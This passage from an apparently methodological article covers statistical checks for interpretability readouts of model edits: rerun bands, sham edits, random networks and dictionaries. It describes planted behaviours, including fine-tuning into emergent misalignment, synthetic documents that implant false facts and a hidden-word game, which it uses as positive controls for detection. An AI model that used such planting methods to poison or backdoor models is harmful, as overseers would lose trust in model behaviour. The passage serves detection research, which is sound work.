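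The DPO band also leaves out variation from data order, because every run used the training data in the same order. When the researchers trained four more 29-step models with a different order for each, none fell outside the band. The number of models outside the band also depends on how activations are compared. Across five methods of comparison, it ranged from 0 to 3 for the original four 29-step models, while all the SFT models were outside the band on all five.

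The GRPO models stayed inside their band, although GRPO clearly taught the model its task: accuracy on 100 held-out function-calling problems rose from 53% to about 89%. SFT changed the graph much more, but its accuracy gain was 11 points, with a 95% interval that includes zero. GRPO may still have changed the model's internals in ways the graphs missed, because the graphs used general text and the accuracy test used function-calling problems. The GRPO band also mixes runs of different lengths and one with a different reward, which makes it wider and harder to exceed. The researchers treat the result as a failure to detect a change, not as evidence that there was none.

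### Why four reruns cannot certify more than 1 in 5

Four reruns of SFT can't support a p-value below 1/5, even though SFT's result looks overwhelming. If SFT changes the graph no more than rerunning SFT does, the original model's graph is like one more rerun. The researcher then has five interchangeable graphs, and the original model's graph has a 1/5 chance of being the one that differs most from the rest.

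A graph is the odd one out if it is further from every other graph than any two of the others are from each other. At most one graph can be the odd one out. If A and B both were, then for any third graph C, the distance A–C would be both larger than B–C, because A is odd, and smaller, because B is odd. So the five graphs' chances of being the odd one out add up to at most 1, and since the graphs are interchangeable, each has the same chance, at most 1/5.

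With k reruns, the limit is 1/(k + 1), the same as for unedited readouts. Reaching the 5% level therefore requires 19 reruns, all outside the band. The 20 SFT reruns reached 1/21. If only one edited model is outside the band, the limit is 1/k, which is slightly weaker.

Comparing two recipes takes fewer runs. At 29 steps, the four SFT models were all further from the original than the four DPO models. There are 70 ways to choose four of eight models, and only two of them put one recipe's models entirely above or below the other's. If the recipe made no difference, complete separation would therefore have a probability of at most 2/70. Chen and colleagues calculated this probability after seeing the data. The result supports the claim that the SFT recipe moves the graph more than the DPO recipe does. The comparison doesn't test whether the DPO recipe moves the graph at all, and it doesn't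 isolate the training method, because the SFT recipe also had a learning rate ten times as high.

Researchers often try to get more information from a few runs by calculating a z-score. Here, the z-score is the distance from the original minus the average distance between reruns, divided by the standard deviation of the distances between reruns. For SFT it is 17.8. Under a normal distribution, a value that extreme has a probability of around 10⁻⁷⁰, but four runs give almost no information about how often extreme values occur.

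Training RoBERTa-large, for example, fails about one time in five, so four runs in a row would all succeed 41% of the time (0.8⁴). Their scores would be almost the same, so the standard deviation would be tiny and the next failed run would have an enormous z-score, even though the recipe hadn't changed. A large z-score means that the difference is big compared with the spread seen so far, but it doesn't reduce the chance that those few runs were unrepresentative.

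The six pairs of reruns are not independent, because they share reruns. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) handles the same problem in comparing five SAEs from different seeds, which give ten pairs. It estimates the error by leaving out one SAE at a time, together with all its pairs. For a difference between two topics, this method gave a 95% interval nearly three times as wide as one that ignored variation between seeds (0.016–0.037 against 0.023–0.030). A researcher can calculate an interval for the average distance between edit reruns in the same way.

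Rounding can also make a z-score meaningless. Chen and colleagues stored another similarity measure, a cosine between edge weights, to four decimal places. For the 15 pairs of GRPO models, the rounded cosine took only three values, 0.9989, 0.9990 and 0.9991, so its standard deviation was 0.000046. Dividing SFT's difference by this number gave a z-score of −30.7, which they withdrew. They now calculate a z-score only if the standard deviation is larger than the smallest step in the recorded values. At full precision, the cosine still put all four SFT reruns outside their band, so the difference was real.

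Even a significant result doesn't show how reliably a recipe produces a change. If SFT moved the graph outside the band in only half of its runs, there would still be a 6% chance of seeing that change in four runs out of four. Seeing it in 20 runs out of 20 is much stronger evidence, because a recipe that failed in 14% of its runs would have only about a 5% chance of producing that result.

### A change that every run shares

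The 1/(k + 1) argument treats the original model as one more rerun, but Chen and colleagues acknowledge that every run starts from that model. They therefore don't claim that the limit is conservative for their data. They also warn that a model inside the band may contain a change that all the runs share.

A simple calculation, which is not in their paper, shows how large that shared change can be. Treat each readout as a vector, such as the list of all edge weights, and suppose that

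readout of run i = B + δ + ε_i

where B is the original model's readout, δ is the shift that every run shares, and ε_i is independent noise with an average of zero. The total variance of the noise is σ², which is the expected value of |ε_i|². The expected squared distances are then

- from the original to a run: |δ|² + σ²
- from one run to another: 2σ²

Both runs contain the shared shift, so it cancels out of the distance between them. A typical run is therefore outside the band only if |δ|² + σ² > 2σ², that is, if |δ| > σ. A smaller shared shift goes undetected, and more reruns don't help if the researcher compares them one at a time.

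Averaging the readouts of k reruns reduces the total variance of the noise to σ²/k, so the expected squared distance from the original to the average is |δ|² + σ²/k. The table gives the square root of this quantity for σ = 1.

| Shared shift | Original to one run | Run to run | Original to the average of 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.41 | 0.22 |
| 0.5 | 1.12 | 1.41 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1.02 |
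| 2 | 2.24 | 1.41 | 2.01 |

A shift of 0.5 is well inside the band but more than doubles the distance from the original to the average. With no shift, the original is closer to each run than the runs are to each other. So in this model the band rule is very unlikely to raise a false alarm, but it misses real changes.

The researcher can estimate the square of the shared shift by subtracting half the average squared distance between runs from the average squared distance to the original. In the second row, this gives 1.25 − 1 = 0.25, so the estimated shift is 0.5.

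A researcher can also test the average with only six reruns, by subtracting the original's readout from each run's and measuring the length of the average difference. If there is no shared shift, and the noise is equally likely to point in opposite directions, each difference could just as well have had the opposite sign. The researcher therefore recalculates the length for every combination of signs. Six runs have 64 combinations, which form pairs of equal length because reversing every sign leaves the length unchanged. Under those assumptions, the actual combination has at most a 2/64 chance, or about 3%, of giving a greater length than every combination outside its pair.

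The calculation also suggests another way to read the DPO result. For graphs of equal size, simple counting gives the share of changed edges that two runs have in common:

share in common ≈ 1 − (distance between runs) / (2 × distance from the original)

With the average distances, this is 1 − 0.0356/(2 × 0.0594), or about 70%, for SFT. For DPO at 29 steps it is about 51%. Two DPO runs therefore changed many of the same edges, which could mean that DPO has a consistent effect that the band can't detect.

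But the overlap could also come from the original graph. If rounding put some of its edges on the wrong side of the 10,000-edge cut-off, every DPO run would seem to have changed those edges. Rounding is a serious possibility because switching GPUs changed the original graph about as much as DPO did. Rounding would also explain why the distance hardly grew between 12 and 60 steps.

The distances alone can't show whether the DPO runs share changes because of DPO or because of rounding error in the original model's readout. A researcher could make several readouts of the original with harmless numerical variations, such as permuted hidden units, and average their edge weights. This would remove most of the rounding error. If the DPO runs still had as many changes in common, a shared effect of DPO would be the better explanation. The six-rerun test needs the same precaution, because an error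 in the original's readout appears in every difference.

### What changed in the SFT graph

To test whether the SFT result depended on the SAEs' learned directions, Chen and colleagues replaced them with random ones and kept the same number of active features. SFT still differed from the GRPO band by about as much, with a z-score of −16.4 compared with −15.9 for the trained SAEs. This suggests that the method can detect a change in the activations without meaningful features, though they tried only one set of random directions.

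Describing the change still requires the trained SAEs. The researchers looked at 138 edges that were in the graphs of the original model and all six GRPO models but not in the SFT graph. Of these, 86 led to a single feature that fires on 62% of tokens, mostly numbers, spaces and markup. The edges that lost the most weight came from features for boilerplate text and common function words. This could mean that SFT taught the model to attend less to boilerplate.

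These connections no longer appeared in the graph after SFT, but their causal influence was no weaker when the researchers tested it with an intervention. Removing the boilerplate features' contribution at layer 14 raised the activation of the common feature at layer 22 by 4.9% in the original model and 5.7% in the SFT model.

A larger test showed that the features with changed edges matter to the model's output. For 4,816 new passages, the researchers replaced the activations of features whose edges appeared only in the SFT graph with activations from another passage. With the full 10,000 edges, this changed the SFT model's predictions 12 times as much on average as doing the same to matched random features. The ratio of the medians was only 3.5, so a minority of passages with very large effects raised the average.

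If SFT had created a new mechanism from these features, they should matter more in the SFT model than in the original. To test this, the researchers calculated

J = [Δ(SFT, S) − Δ(SFT, O)] − [Δ(original, S) − Δ(original, O)]

where Δ(M, F) is how much disturbing the features F changes the output of model M, S is the set specific to the SFT graph, and O is the set specific to the original's graph. A new mechanism would make J positive. It was −0.016 with 10,000 edges and −0.027 with 5,000, and both 95% intervals excluded zero. With 2,000 edges the test was invalid, because the features specific to the original's graph had less effect than random ones.

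The negative values are small. With 10,000 edges, J is about 4% of the effect of disturbing the SFT-specific features in the SFT model. But a new mechanism would make J positive. The researchers had decided in advance to call the overall result mixed if the findings conflicted across the three graph sizes, and they no longer describe the change as "rewiring".

The reproducible change may instead be a general trace of narrow training data. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) found that fine-tuning on a narrow subject biases a model's activations even on unrelated text. In a model trained on precise cake-baking techniques, the activation differences on the first few tokens of unrelated text pointed to words like "precision" and "cake". Chen and colleagues trained on 900 function-calling examples and say that their SFT result may be a bias of this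 kind. Repeating the edit can't rule this out, because the bias would appear in every run.

The researchers also repeated the analysis on function-calling prompts, where the effects might be clearest. The graphs varied much more between runs on these prompts, and the standard deviation of the overlap between GRPO models rose from 0.0016 to 0.0403. An edit would have had to change the overlap by about 0.081 to be flagged, but SFT had changed it by only 0.025 on general text. Even SFT, the positive control (an edit the method should detect), did not stand out on the function-calling prompts (z = −1.06), so the GRPO models' failure to stand out there is uninformative.

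### Edits that involve little randomness

Some edits change the weights by a formula instead of by training. For example, a program can rewrite one stored fact by calculating a small change to a single weight matrix from a few prompts about that fact. If the calculation uses no random numbers, rerunning it with a new seed gives the same weights. The distances between reruns are then zero, and every edit that changes the readout falls outside the band. Ten identical reruns contain no more information than one, so the 1/(k + 1) limit doesn't apply.

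The researcher has to vary something else, and what to vary depends on the claim. If the claim is that this method of rewriting facts disturbs a certain feature, the researcher should edit a sample of many different facts, each time starting from the original model, and see how much the readouts differ. If the program calculates the edit from prompts, the wording of the prompts is a second source of variation.

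Suppose a feature's change has a standard deviation of 0.04 between facts and 0.02 between wordings of the same fact (both numbers are invented). Editing one fact ten times, with a different wording each time, estimates the average change over all facts with a standard error of √(0.04² + 0.02²/10), or 0.040. Editing ten facts once each gives √((0.04² + 0.02²)/10), or 0.014. The first design is less precise because it tests only one fact and the claim covers others, even though its ten results are closer together and so look more consistent.

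The meaning of the shared shift δ also depends on what is repeated. In reruns of one recipe, δ is the effect of the whole recipe. Across edits of different facts, δ is whatever the editing method does regardless of the fact, and the change specific to each fact is part of the variation around δ. Averaging over facts therefore measures the method's general side effects but loses the effect of any particular fact.

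Researchers choose settings such as the layer or the strength of the edit rather than drawing them at random from a population, so an average over five layers has no obvious meaning. It is better to report the result at each setting and limit the claim to the settings where it holds.

### When only one edited model exists

Outside researchers usually get one checkpoint from a developer and can't afford to repeat the training. Chen and colleagues faced this problem with Tulu 3, a public series of models trained from Llama-3.1-8B with SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning. SFT moved the graph by a distance of 0.33, and DPO moved it a further 0.20. Two versions of the reinforcement-learning stage, both trained from the same DPO model, were 0.04 and 0.09 from that model and 0.10 from each other.

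The two versions are the only available evidence of how much the outcome varies, but they also differ in their training algorithm. Even if they were true reruns, two runs could not give a p-value below 1/3. The researchers looked for a second public DPO model trained from the same SFT parent and found none. They present the Tulu results as a comparison without a proper noise floor.

A band measured on a recipe that needs less compute can be too narrow for the recipe being tested. On Qwen3-1.7B, reruns of LoRA SFT were 0.030–0.039 apart, while reruns that trained all the weights on the same data for the same number of steps were 0.095–0.126 apart. Judged against the LoRA band, an ordinary difference between two full-training reruns would look like a large effect. Checkpoints from different points in one training run also can't replace reruns, because they share starting values and data order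 and will usually resemble each other more than separate runs do.

A researcher with only one edited model can still make a well-supported claim about that model, because the measured change only has to exceed the tool's noise. If other developers have published models trained for the same purpose with different recipes, a change that appears in all of them is some evidence about that kind of edit. If the recipe is small enough to repeat, reruns may take less compute than expected. Chen and colleagues estimate that the main results in their paper took about 35 GPU-hours, and each graph took less than ten minutes.

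Before generalizing from a published checkpoint, the researcher should also find out how the developer chose it. Choi and colleagues found two model cards that described the released model as the best of three seeds. If scores are normally distributed across runs, the best of three is on average about 0.85 standard deviations above the recipe's mean. Any readout that correlates with the score will shift too, so a new run of the same recipe would probably show a smaller change.

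## Known edits, sham edits and random baselines

Noise floors and edit reruns can show that a difference is unlikely to be random. They don't show how small a change the tool could have detected, or whether the content of the edit caused the difference, since any training of the same length might have had the same effect.

### The smallest change a design can detect

If a readout changes by less than the threshold, the result is a non-detection, though there may still be a true change. How informative a non-detection is depends on the minimum detectable change, which is the smallest true change that the design would reliably flag, usually meaning 80% of the time.

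The minimum detectable change is larger than the threshold, because if the true change exactly equals the threshold, noise pushes the measured difference below it half the time. For roughly normal noise and a test at the 5% level,

minimum detectable change = (1.96 + 0.84) × standard deviation of the difference

The 1.96 sets the threshold, and adding 0.84 raises the detection rate from 50% to 80%. Here are the results for the earlier example of a feature's average activation, where tool noise had a standard deviation of 0.05.

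| Design (invented numbers) | Threshold | Minimum detectable change | Chance of flagging a true change of 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent tool runs, ρ = 0 | 0.139 | 0.198 | 29% |
| Shared random choices, ρ = 0.8 | 0.062 | 0.089 | 89% |

For a claim about a kind of edit, the relevant noise is the variation between reruns of the edit. The five invented reruns in the same example had a standard deviation of 0.061. With so few runs, both multipliers must come from the t distribution, so the minimum detectable change is about (2.78 + 0.94) × 0.061/√5, or 0.10. The average change in those reruns was 0.036, and the researcher would need about 25 reruns to detect an average effect of that size reliably.

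### Evidence that a change is small

A researcher needs an equivalence test to claim that an edit left a readout practically unchanged. Chen and colleagues did not run one on their GRPO result. In an ordinary test, researchers assume no change until the data contradict it, so a small, noisy experiment will usually seem to support "no change". In an equivalence test, they assume the change is at least as large as some margin, and the data have to rule that out.

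The standard procedure uses two one-sided tests, one against an increase as large as the margin and one against a decrease of the same size. If each test uses the 5% level, this is the same as checking whether the 90% interval for the change lies entirely between minus the margin and plus the margin. For the five reruns, the 90% interval runs from −0.022 to 0.094. The researcher can therefore conclude that the recipe's average effect is smaller than 0.10 in either direction, but the same data are inconclusive for a margin of 0.05.

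The researcher therefore has to set the margin before seeing the result, since anyone can find a margin wide enough to pass afterwards. The margin should reflect how large a change would matter, not how noisy the tool is. A researcher could measure how much the readout changes after the weakest edit that visibly alters the model's behaviour and set the margin at half that amount, though none of the studies described here has tried this.

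A change can be both real and smaller than the margin. If the interval ran from 0.02 to 0.04, the researcher could report that the edit raised the feature, but by less than 0.05. For a distance between feature lists or circuits, only the upper end of the interval matters, because a distance cannot be negative.

### Planted behaviours

The formula for the minimum detectable change doesn't apply to lists and circuits. For these, the best evidence of a tool's sensitivity is a positive control, a test on an edit with a known effect. To set one up, researchers usually fine-tune a model to have a particular unusual behaviour and call the result a model organism. If a tool cannot find the planted behaviour, its failure to find anything in another model means little.

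*Delta-Crosscoder* evaluates a new crosscoder design on ten of these test models. Six were versions of two base models that had developed emergent misalignment from training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports. Two had learned a false fact from 40,000 synthetic documents, for example that professional bakers recommend a 450°F oven for cakes. One played a guessing game in which it hid the word "gold", and one had come to prefer cats through training on number sequences.

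Standard crosscoders tend to miss such narrow edits, so the new design adds a term to the training loss for the difference between the two models:

‖(h_B − h_A) − (D_B − D_A)z‖²

Here h_A and h_B are the activations of the original and edited models, D_A and D_B contain the feature directions for each model, and z contains the feature activations. The design reserves 20% of the features for concepts that both models share and leaves them out of this term, so the other features must account for the difference. The training text also includes answers written by each model, so it covers cases where the two behave differently.

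For each test model, the researchers took the three unreserved features whose directions were longest in the edited model relative to the original. They steered the models with each feature and read the passages that activated it most. A method succeeded if at least one of its features passed these checks. Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten models. The earlier design with reserved shared features succeeded on six, and a BatchTopK crosscoder with 400 active features succeeded on four. For the BatchTopK crosscoder with 200 active features, the paper lists five successes in one place and counts four in another.

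The paper uses "false positive" to mean a failure to find any causal feature, which is usually called a false negative or a miss. It reports a rate of 0% for Delta-Crosscoder and 40% for the design with six successes. These rates measure sensitivity, not how often a method reports a feature unrelated to the edit. The paper also reports that in most of the test models, only the top-ranked of the three features affected the planted behaviour. The other two would usually count as false positives, unless they represent some other real effect of the fine-tuning.

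Ten test models are also too few to rank the methods closely. A method that succeeds on all ten could still have a true miss rate of up to 26%. Delta-Crosscoder and the design with six successes differed on four models. If the two were equally good, all four differences would favour the same method 12.5% of the time. One of the ten successes was also weak. Steering with the feature for the cat preference had inconsistent effects on unrelated prompts, and in the base model it increased talk of animals in general.

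As a null test, the researchers applied Delta-Crosscoder to two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. On a scale where 0.5 means that a feature's two directions are equally long, every unreserved feature scored between 0.492 and 0.506, and none passed the steering checks. Delta-Crosscoder therefore passed this unedited comparison, but the test is easy because the activation differences between identical copies are zero. Fine-tuning on harmless text would produce real differences, and a method built to amplify small differences might find features in those too.

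### Why narrow edits are easy to find

A tool that detects planted behaviours may still miss the effects of ordinary training. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* covers 33 test models with the same four kinds of planted behaviour, built from models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers ran each model on 10,000 random web texts, before and after fine-tuning, and averaged the difference in middle-layer activations at each of the first five tokens. They used the model itself to translate these average differences into words, and also used the differences to steer the model's output.

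A GPT-5 agent was given the activation results and asked to work out what each model had been trained on. With five further prompts to the models, it identified at least the general subject in 91% of cases. An agent without the activation results did so in 39% of cases, even with 50 prompts. For specific details, such as the content of a false fact, the rates were 30% with the activation results and 1% without them.

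The researchers suspect that overfitting causes the traces. If every training example concerns cakes, the model can lower its training loss by representing cakes all the time. To test this, they kept the 40,000 fine-tuning examples and mixed in ordinary web text. Adding one web text for every ten examples weakened the traces substantially. With equal amounts of both, the agents no longer averaged above 2 on the five-point grading scale, where 2 means identifying the general subject. Ordinary chat training, which uses varied data, left few or no detectable traces.

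Mixing can also weaken the planted behaviour. In Llama 3.2 1B, the traces fell to the baseline at the lowest mixing ratio, but the model also adopted the false facts less fully. A tool that finds nothing in such a model may be right, so the researcher has to measure the behaviour at every mixing ratio.

These results suggest a new proposal, a graded positive control. The researcher would plant the same behaviour several times with increasing amounts of unrelated data, run the tool on each model, and report the weakest edit it still detects. Delta-Crosscoder's ten test models had the same kinds of planted behaviour as these 33, so its ten successes are evidence only of sensitivity to narrow edits. The other crosscoders missed about half of the edits, so detecting them was not easy for every tool.

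### Training without the content

Even if a tool has passed a positive control and the measured change exceeds both the noise floor and the rerun band, the change could still come from the training process rather than the content of the training data. For example, in the study of emergent misalignment that traced features to training data, some features moved whether the model was fine-tuned on harmful or harmless data.

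A sham edit tests for this by copying the procedure and size of the real edit but leaving out the intended content. None of the studies described here ran a sham edit that matched the real edit in steps, data volume and weight change, so the design below is a proposal.

If a model is fine-tuned on bad medical advice, the sham edit could use the same questions with good answers of similar length, and the same number of examples, number of steps, batch size and learning rate. Any difference between the two edited models should then come from the quality of the advice. If the sham edit used ordinary web text instead, the difference could also come from the medical subject or the question-and-answer format. The right sham edit depends on which of these effects the researcher wants to measure.

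The size of the weight change, which is the square root of the summed squared changes in all the weights, is harder to match. The original model probably gives good medical answers already, so training on more of them may change its weights less than training on bad ones. The researcher can train the sham model for longer, but then the two models no longer have the same number of training steps. The researcher can also multiply the sham model's weight change by a constant, but this gives a model that no training run produced. Making a sham model each way and checking that the results agree would be safer than relying on one.

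Random noise added to the weights makes a poor sham edit, even when it matches the real edit in total size. Training often changes the weights mainly in a few directions, and LoRA restricts it to a few, whereas random noise spreads over all directions. The two can therefore affect the activations very differently.

The estimated effect of the content is the average readout of the edited models minus that of the sham models. This difference does not depend on the original model's readout, so it is unaffected by any error in that readout, such as the rounding error that might explain the DPO results.

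In an invented example, a feature rises by an average of 0.12 in four runs of the real edit and 0.09 in four runs of the sham edit, with a standard deviation between runs of 0.02 in both groups. The rise of 0.12 is far above the noise. But the content accounts for only 0.03 of it, which is below the threshold of 0.035 for a difference between two groups of four runs (2.447 × 0.02 × √(1/4 + 1/4)). The researcher can conclude that the training raised the feature, but not that the bad advice did.

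The researcher has to directly test the difference between the effects of the real and sham edits. Finding that only the real edit exceeds the noise floor isn't enough. With a floor of 0.05, a real edit at 0.06 and a sham edit at 0.04 fall on different sides but differ by only 0.02.

### Scaling and undoing the edit

Two further checks need no training. Both are also proposals, since none of the studies described here has used them to test a readout. The first treats the weight change as a dose:

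W(α) = W₀ + α(W₁ − W₀)

The researcher can apply a fraction α of the edit, so that α = 0 gives the original weights W₀ and α = 1 gives the edited weights W₁, and run the tool at, say, α = 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. If the edit had no effect and the five readouts had independent noise, the probability that they would rise at every step is 1/5!, or 1 in 120. This probability doesn't apply to a deterministic tool on fixed prompts, because models with similar weights then tend to have similar readouts whatever the edit was.

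A steady rise shows that the readout depends on the weight change, but a sham edit could produce one too. Comparing the readout with the behaviour is more informative. If the model starts to give harmful answers between α = 0.6 and 0.8, but the "toxic persona" feature has already reached its full level at α = 0.3, the feature's rise can't be enough to cause the behaviour.

In the second check, the researcher restores the original weights. Restoring all of them should return the readout to its original value, up to tool noise. If it doesn't, something else changed between the two measurements, such as the GPU or a software library.

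Restoring one layer at a time can locate the cause. If the readout comes from layer 14 and restoring layer 9 removes most of the change, the edit to layer 9 was necessary for most of the change. Restoring layer 20 should not affect the readout on fixed text, because the model computes layer 14 before layer 20. If the readout changes by more than tool noise, the code probably has a bug.

The effects of single layers may not add up to the effect of the whole edit. If the edits to layers 9 and 11 can each produce the change alone, restoring only one of those layers will appear to do nothing. The researcher can test for this by also putting each edited layer into the original model on its own.

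### Inputs unrelated to the edit

The researcher can also compare the change on relevant prompts with the change on unrelated ones. Suppose the toxic persona feature rises by 0.12 on medical questions. If it also rises by 0.11 on encyclopedia articles, the edit has raised the feature almost everywhere, and it would be misleading to write that "the feature responds to medical questions after fine-tuning". If it rises by only 0.01 on the articles, that description is much better supported.

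A uniform rise isn't necessarily an artefact, because the content of an edit can affect unrelated inputs. The narrow test models, for example, had clear traces of their training subject on random web text. A large change on unrelated prompts is a side effect when the edit targets a single fact, but it could be the main effect in emergent misalignment.

The noise floor has to be measured separately for each set of prompts. Relevant prompts can be much noisier than general text, as Chen and colleagues found with function-calling prompts.

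### Random networks

Some analyses produce convincing results for models that have learned nothing. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it tested many regions without correcting for the number of tests.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reproduces this with a version of BERT whose weights are random. The researchers passed 300 sentences from film reviews through the model and looked for activation patterns that correlated with whether a review was positive. They found several when they did not correct for multiple tests. A probe (a simple classifier trained on the activations) also did better than guessing, and such a correction would not necessarily remove that kind of result.

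The paper proposes a hypothesis test against random networks. The researcher first chooses a statistic T that measures how well the explanation fits, such as the accuracy of a probe, and calculates it for the trained model. The researcher then creates B copies of the model with random weights, repeats the whole analysis on each one, and calculates

p = (1 + number of random models with T at least as large) / (B + 1)

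The lowest possible p-value is therefore 1/(B + 1), the same limit as for edit reruns.

The researchers applied the test to three kinds of probe, with 100 random models each time.

- **Sentiment in BERT.** Probes on every layer of the trained model beat guessing by a wide margin, but none was statistically distinguishable from probes on the random models.
- **Parts of speech in BERT.** Only the middle layers beat the random models.
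- **Locations of places in Pythia 160M.** Here the researchers kept the trained word embeddings (the vectors that represent each token at the input) and randomized the layers after them. A probe on the embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance in latitude and longitude. After the random layers, this fell to about 38%. The later layers of the trained model did clearly better than the random ones.

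Random layers do so well because they preserve much of the information in the input. A review that contains "awful" is easy to classify from any vector that still reflects its words. The probe's accuracy is therefore no evidence that BERT's trained layers compute sentiment, though they may still do so.

Beating random networks shows that a readout reflects more than the architecture and the input, but it doesn't show that an edit caused the result. If a probe on a fine-tuned model beats all 100 random networks, the same probe on the original model may well beat them too, since most of what separates both models from a random one comes from the original training.

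The same formula would apply to an edit if sham-edited models replaced the random networks and T measured the size of the change from the original. This version of the test is a proposal.

### Random dictionaries

A baseline can also randomize part of the tool instead of the model. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs with some parts fixed at random values. One type had random decoder directions, so training could affect when each feature fires but not its direction. Another had random encoder directions and learned the decoder. In a third, "soft-frozen" type, the decoder directions could move, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

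The researchers conclude that these baselines match fully trained SAEs on standard tests. In the headline figures, the baselines score 0.87 against the trained SAEs' 0.90 for the accuracy of automatic labels, 0.69 against 0.72 for classifying text with one feature, and 0.73 against 0.72 for changing facts with RAVEL. However, how closely the scores match depends on the baseline. These results are for SAEs on Gemma 2 2B.

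| Test | Fully trained | Soft-frozen decoder | Random decoder | Random encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance, JumpReLU SAE | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| RAVEL score, BatchTopK SAE | 0.72–0.74 | up to 0.78 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.63 |

The soft-frozen SAEs matched the trained ones or came close, but they are the least random of the three. A feature with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting direction still has 36% of its squared length free (1 − 0.8²), so a feature that starts at right angles to a concept can reach a cosine of 0.6 with it, far more than a random direction would have by chance. The SAEs with fully random directions did clearly worse on both tests in the table, but still well enough to show that a good score needs a baseline to compare it with. At one sparsity setting, a random decoder and a trained one both scored 0.70 on classifying text with one feature.

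In a second experiment, Korznikov and colleagues generated activations from 3,200 known features, some much rarer than others. SAEs of four designs all explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true features, while TopK recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most frequent. An SAE with good reconstruction could therefore miss an edit that creates a rare feature.

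In an edit comparison, using a random dictionary as a baseline shows how much the result depends on the learned features. Chen and colleagues' SFT result was about as clear with random directions, so it does not support the feature labels. To support a claim about a particular feature, the trained dictionary has to do something a random one cannot. Korznikov and colleagues did not test crosscoders, so it is unknown how a crosscoder with random directions would perform in a before-and-after comparison.

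### Removing or restoring the changed features

A feature that changes only after the real edit may still have no influence on the model's behaviour. The researcher can test this by ablating the feature in the edited model. If a feature or set of features causes the new behaviour, ablating it should weaken that behaviour.

Ablation removes everything a feature does, including what it did before the edit. Restoration reverses only the change. With a dictionary that both models share, the researcher replaces the edited model's activation h_B with

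h_B + Σ_{i in S} (f_i^A − f_i^B) · d_i

where d_i is the direction of feature i, and f_i^A and f_i^B are its activations in the original and edited models on the same token. *What Remains After Concept Erasure?* (2026) uses this idea for image generators from which an edit was supposed to remove a concept. Its SAEs are trained only on the original model, so a feature value from the original can be written into the edited model. The method leaves the reconstruction error as it is, which means that a poor SAE does not damage the image by itself. In one check, the results stayed the same when the SAE's explained variance fell from 0.78 to 0.47.

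Any large enough disturbance will change a model's output, so the effect of editing chosen features must be compared with the effect of editing random ones. The random features must fire as often and as strongly as the chosen ones. Removing a feature that fires on 10% of tokens with a strength of 1 takes the same average squared amount out of the activations as removing one that fires on 0.1% of tokens with a strength of 10 (0.1 × 1² = 0.001 × 10²). But the first edit makes many small changes and the second makes a few large ones, so their effects on the output can differ greatly.

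Suppose ablating ten changed features lowers the rate of harmful answers from 40% to 15%. The researcher draws 99 sets of ten unchanged features with similar frequency and strength and ablates each set in the same way. If none of these sets lowers the rate by 25 percentage points or more, the p-value is 1/100. The researcher has to use different prompts for this test than for selecting the features, or the selection will exaggerate the effect.

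Restoration needs a differently matched control, because unchanged features have nearly the same activations in both models. Restoring them does almost nothing, so any changed feature will look important by comparison. One solution, again a proposal, is to keep the per-token amounts f_i^A − f_i^B but apply them along the directions of other features, so that the control disturbs the activations about as much as the real restoration does.

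Random vectors are too weak a control for this purpose. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* explains that later layers may hardly respond to a random direction, so replacing the activations along it has a trivial effect. The researchers instead used 64 control vectors, each the difference between the base model's activations at two random tokens of chat text, because these are more likely to lie along directions the model uses. They replaced the fine-tuned model's activations along the average difference vector with those of the base model. This worsened the fine-tuned model's predictions of its fine-tuning data much more than the same replacement along the control vectors did.

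On ordinary text, the same replacement improved the predictions of the Qwen and Llama models, which supports the overfitting explanation. It made the Gemma model slightly worse, but so did the control vectors. The researchers think fine-tuning had moved this model so far from its base that replacing activations along almost any direction harmed it. Without the controls, the Gemma result would have looked like evidence against overfitting.

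A causal result may also depend on the particular SAE. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li ablated features in two image models, then ablated the matching feature from an SAE trained with another seed, and compared the changes in the output:

error = Σ‖second change − first change‖² / Σ‖first change‖²

A pair passed if the error was at most 0.25. Between 12% and 70% of matched pairs passed, depending on the model, layer and SAE size. None passed when the second SAE had random decoder directions, or when Li shuffled the matches among trained features. Unlike some standard SAE scores, this test clearly separates trained dictionaries from random ones.

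Li also found a cheaper way to predict the outcome, by comparing what the two features add to the activations at their own layer. With unit-length directions, that error equals

1 + r² − 2rcρ

where c is the cosine similarity of the directions, ρ is the cosine similarity of the features' activations across tokens, and r is the ratio of their overall strengths. If c = 0.95, ρ = 0.9 and r = 1, the error is 0.29, so the pair should fail although the directions nearly coincide. On the first set of test images, this prediction was wrong for at most 1.3% of pairs in any setting. A researcher who credits an edit's effect to one feature could use it to find out whether a second SAE has a feature that does the same thing, then confirm the match by ablating both. These results come from unedited image models, so the pass rates for language models may be different.

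The changed features may still matter even if ablating them has no effect. Models often have several pathways that can each produce the same behaviour, so when one is removed, another can compensate. Ablating the features together, or inserting their new values into the original model, may reveal an effect that separate ablations miss. Fujisawa and Kondo, for example, did not find a task-specific effect, but compensation could have hidden one.

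If disturbing the features has a large effect on the edited model, that doesn't prove the edit gave them their role, because they may have been just as important before the edit. The researcher has to disturb the same features in the original model too, as Chen and colleagues did in their test for a new mechanism.
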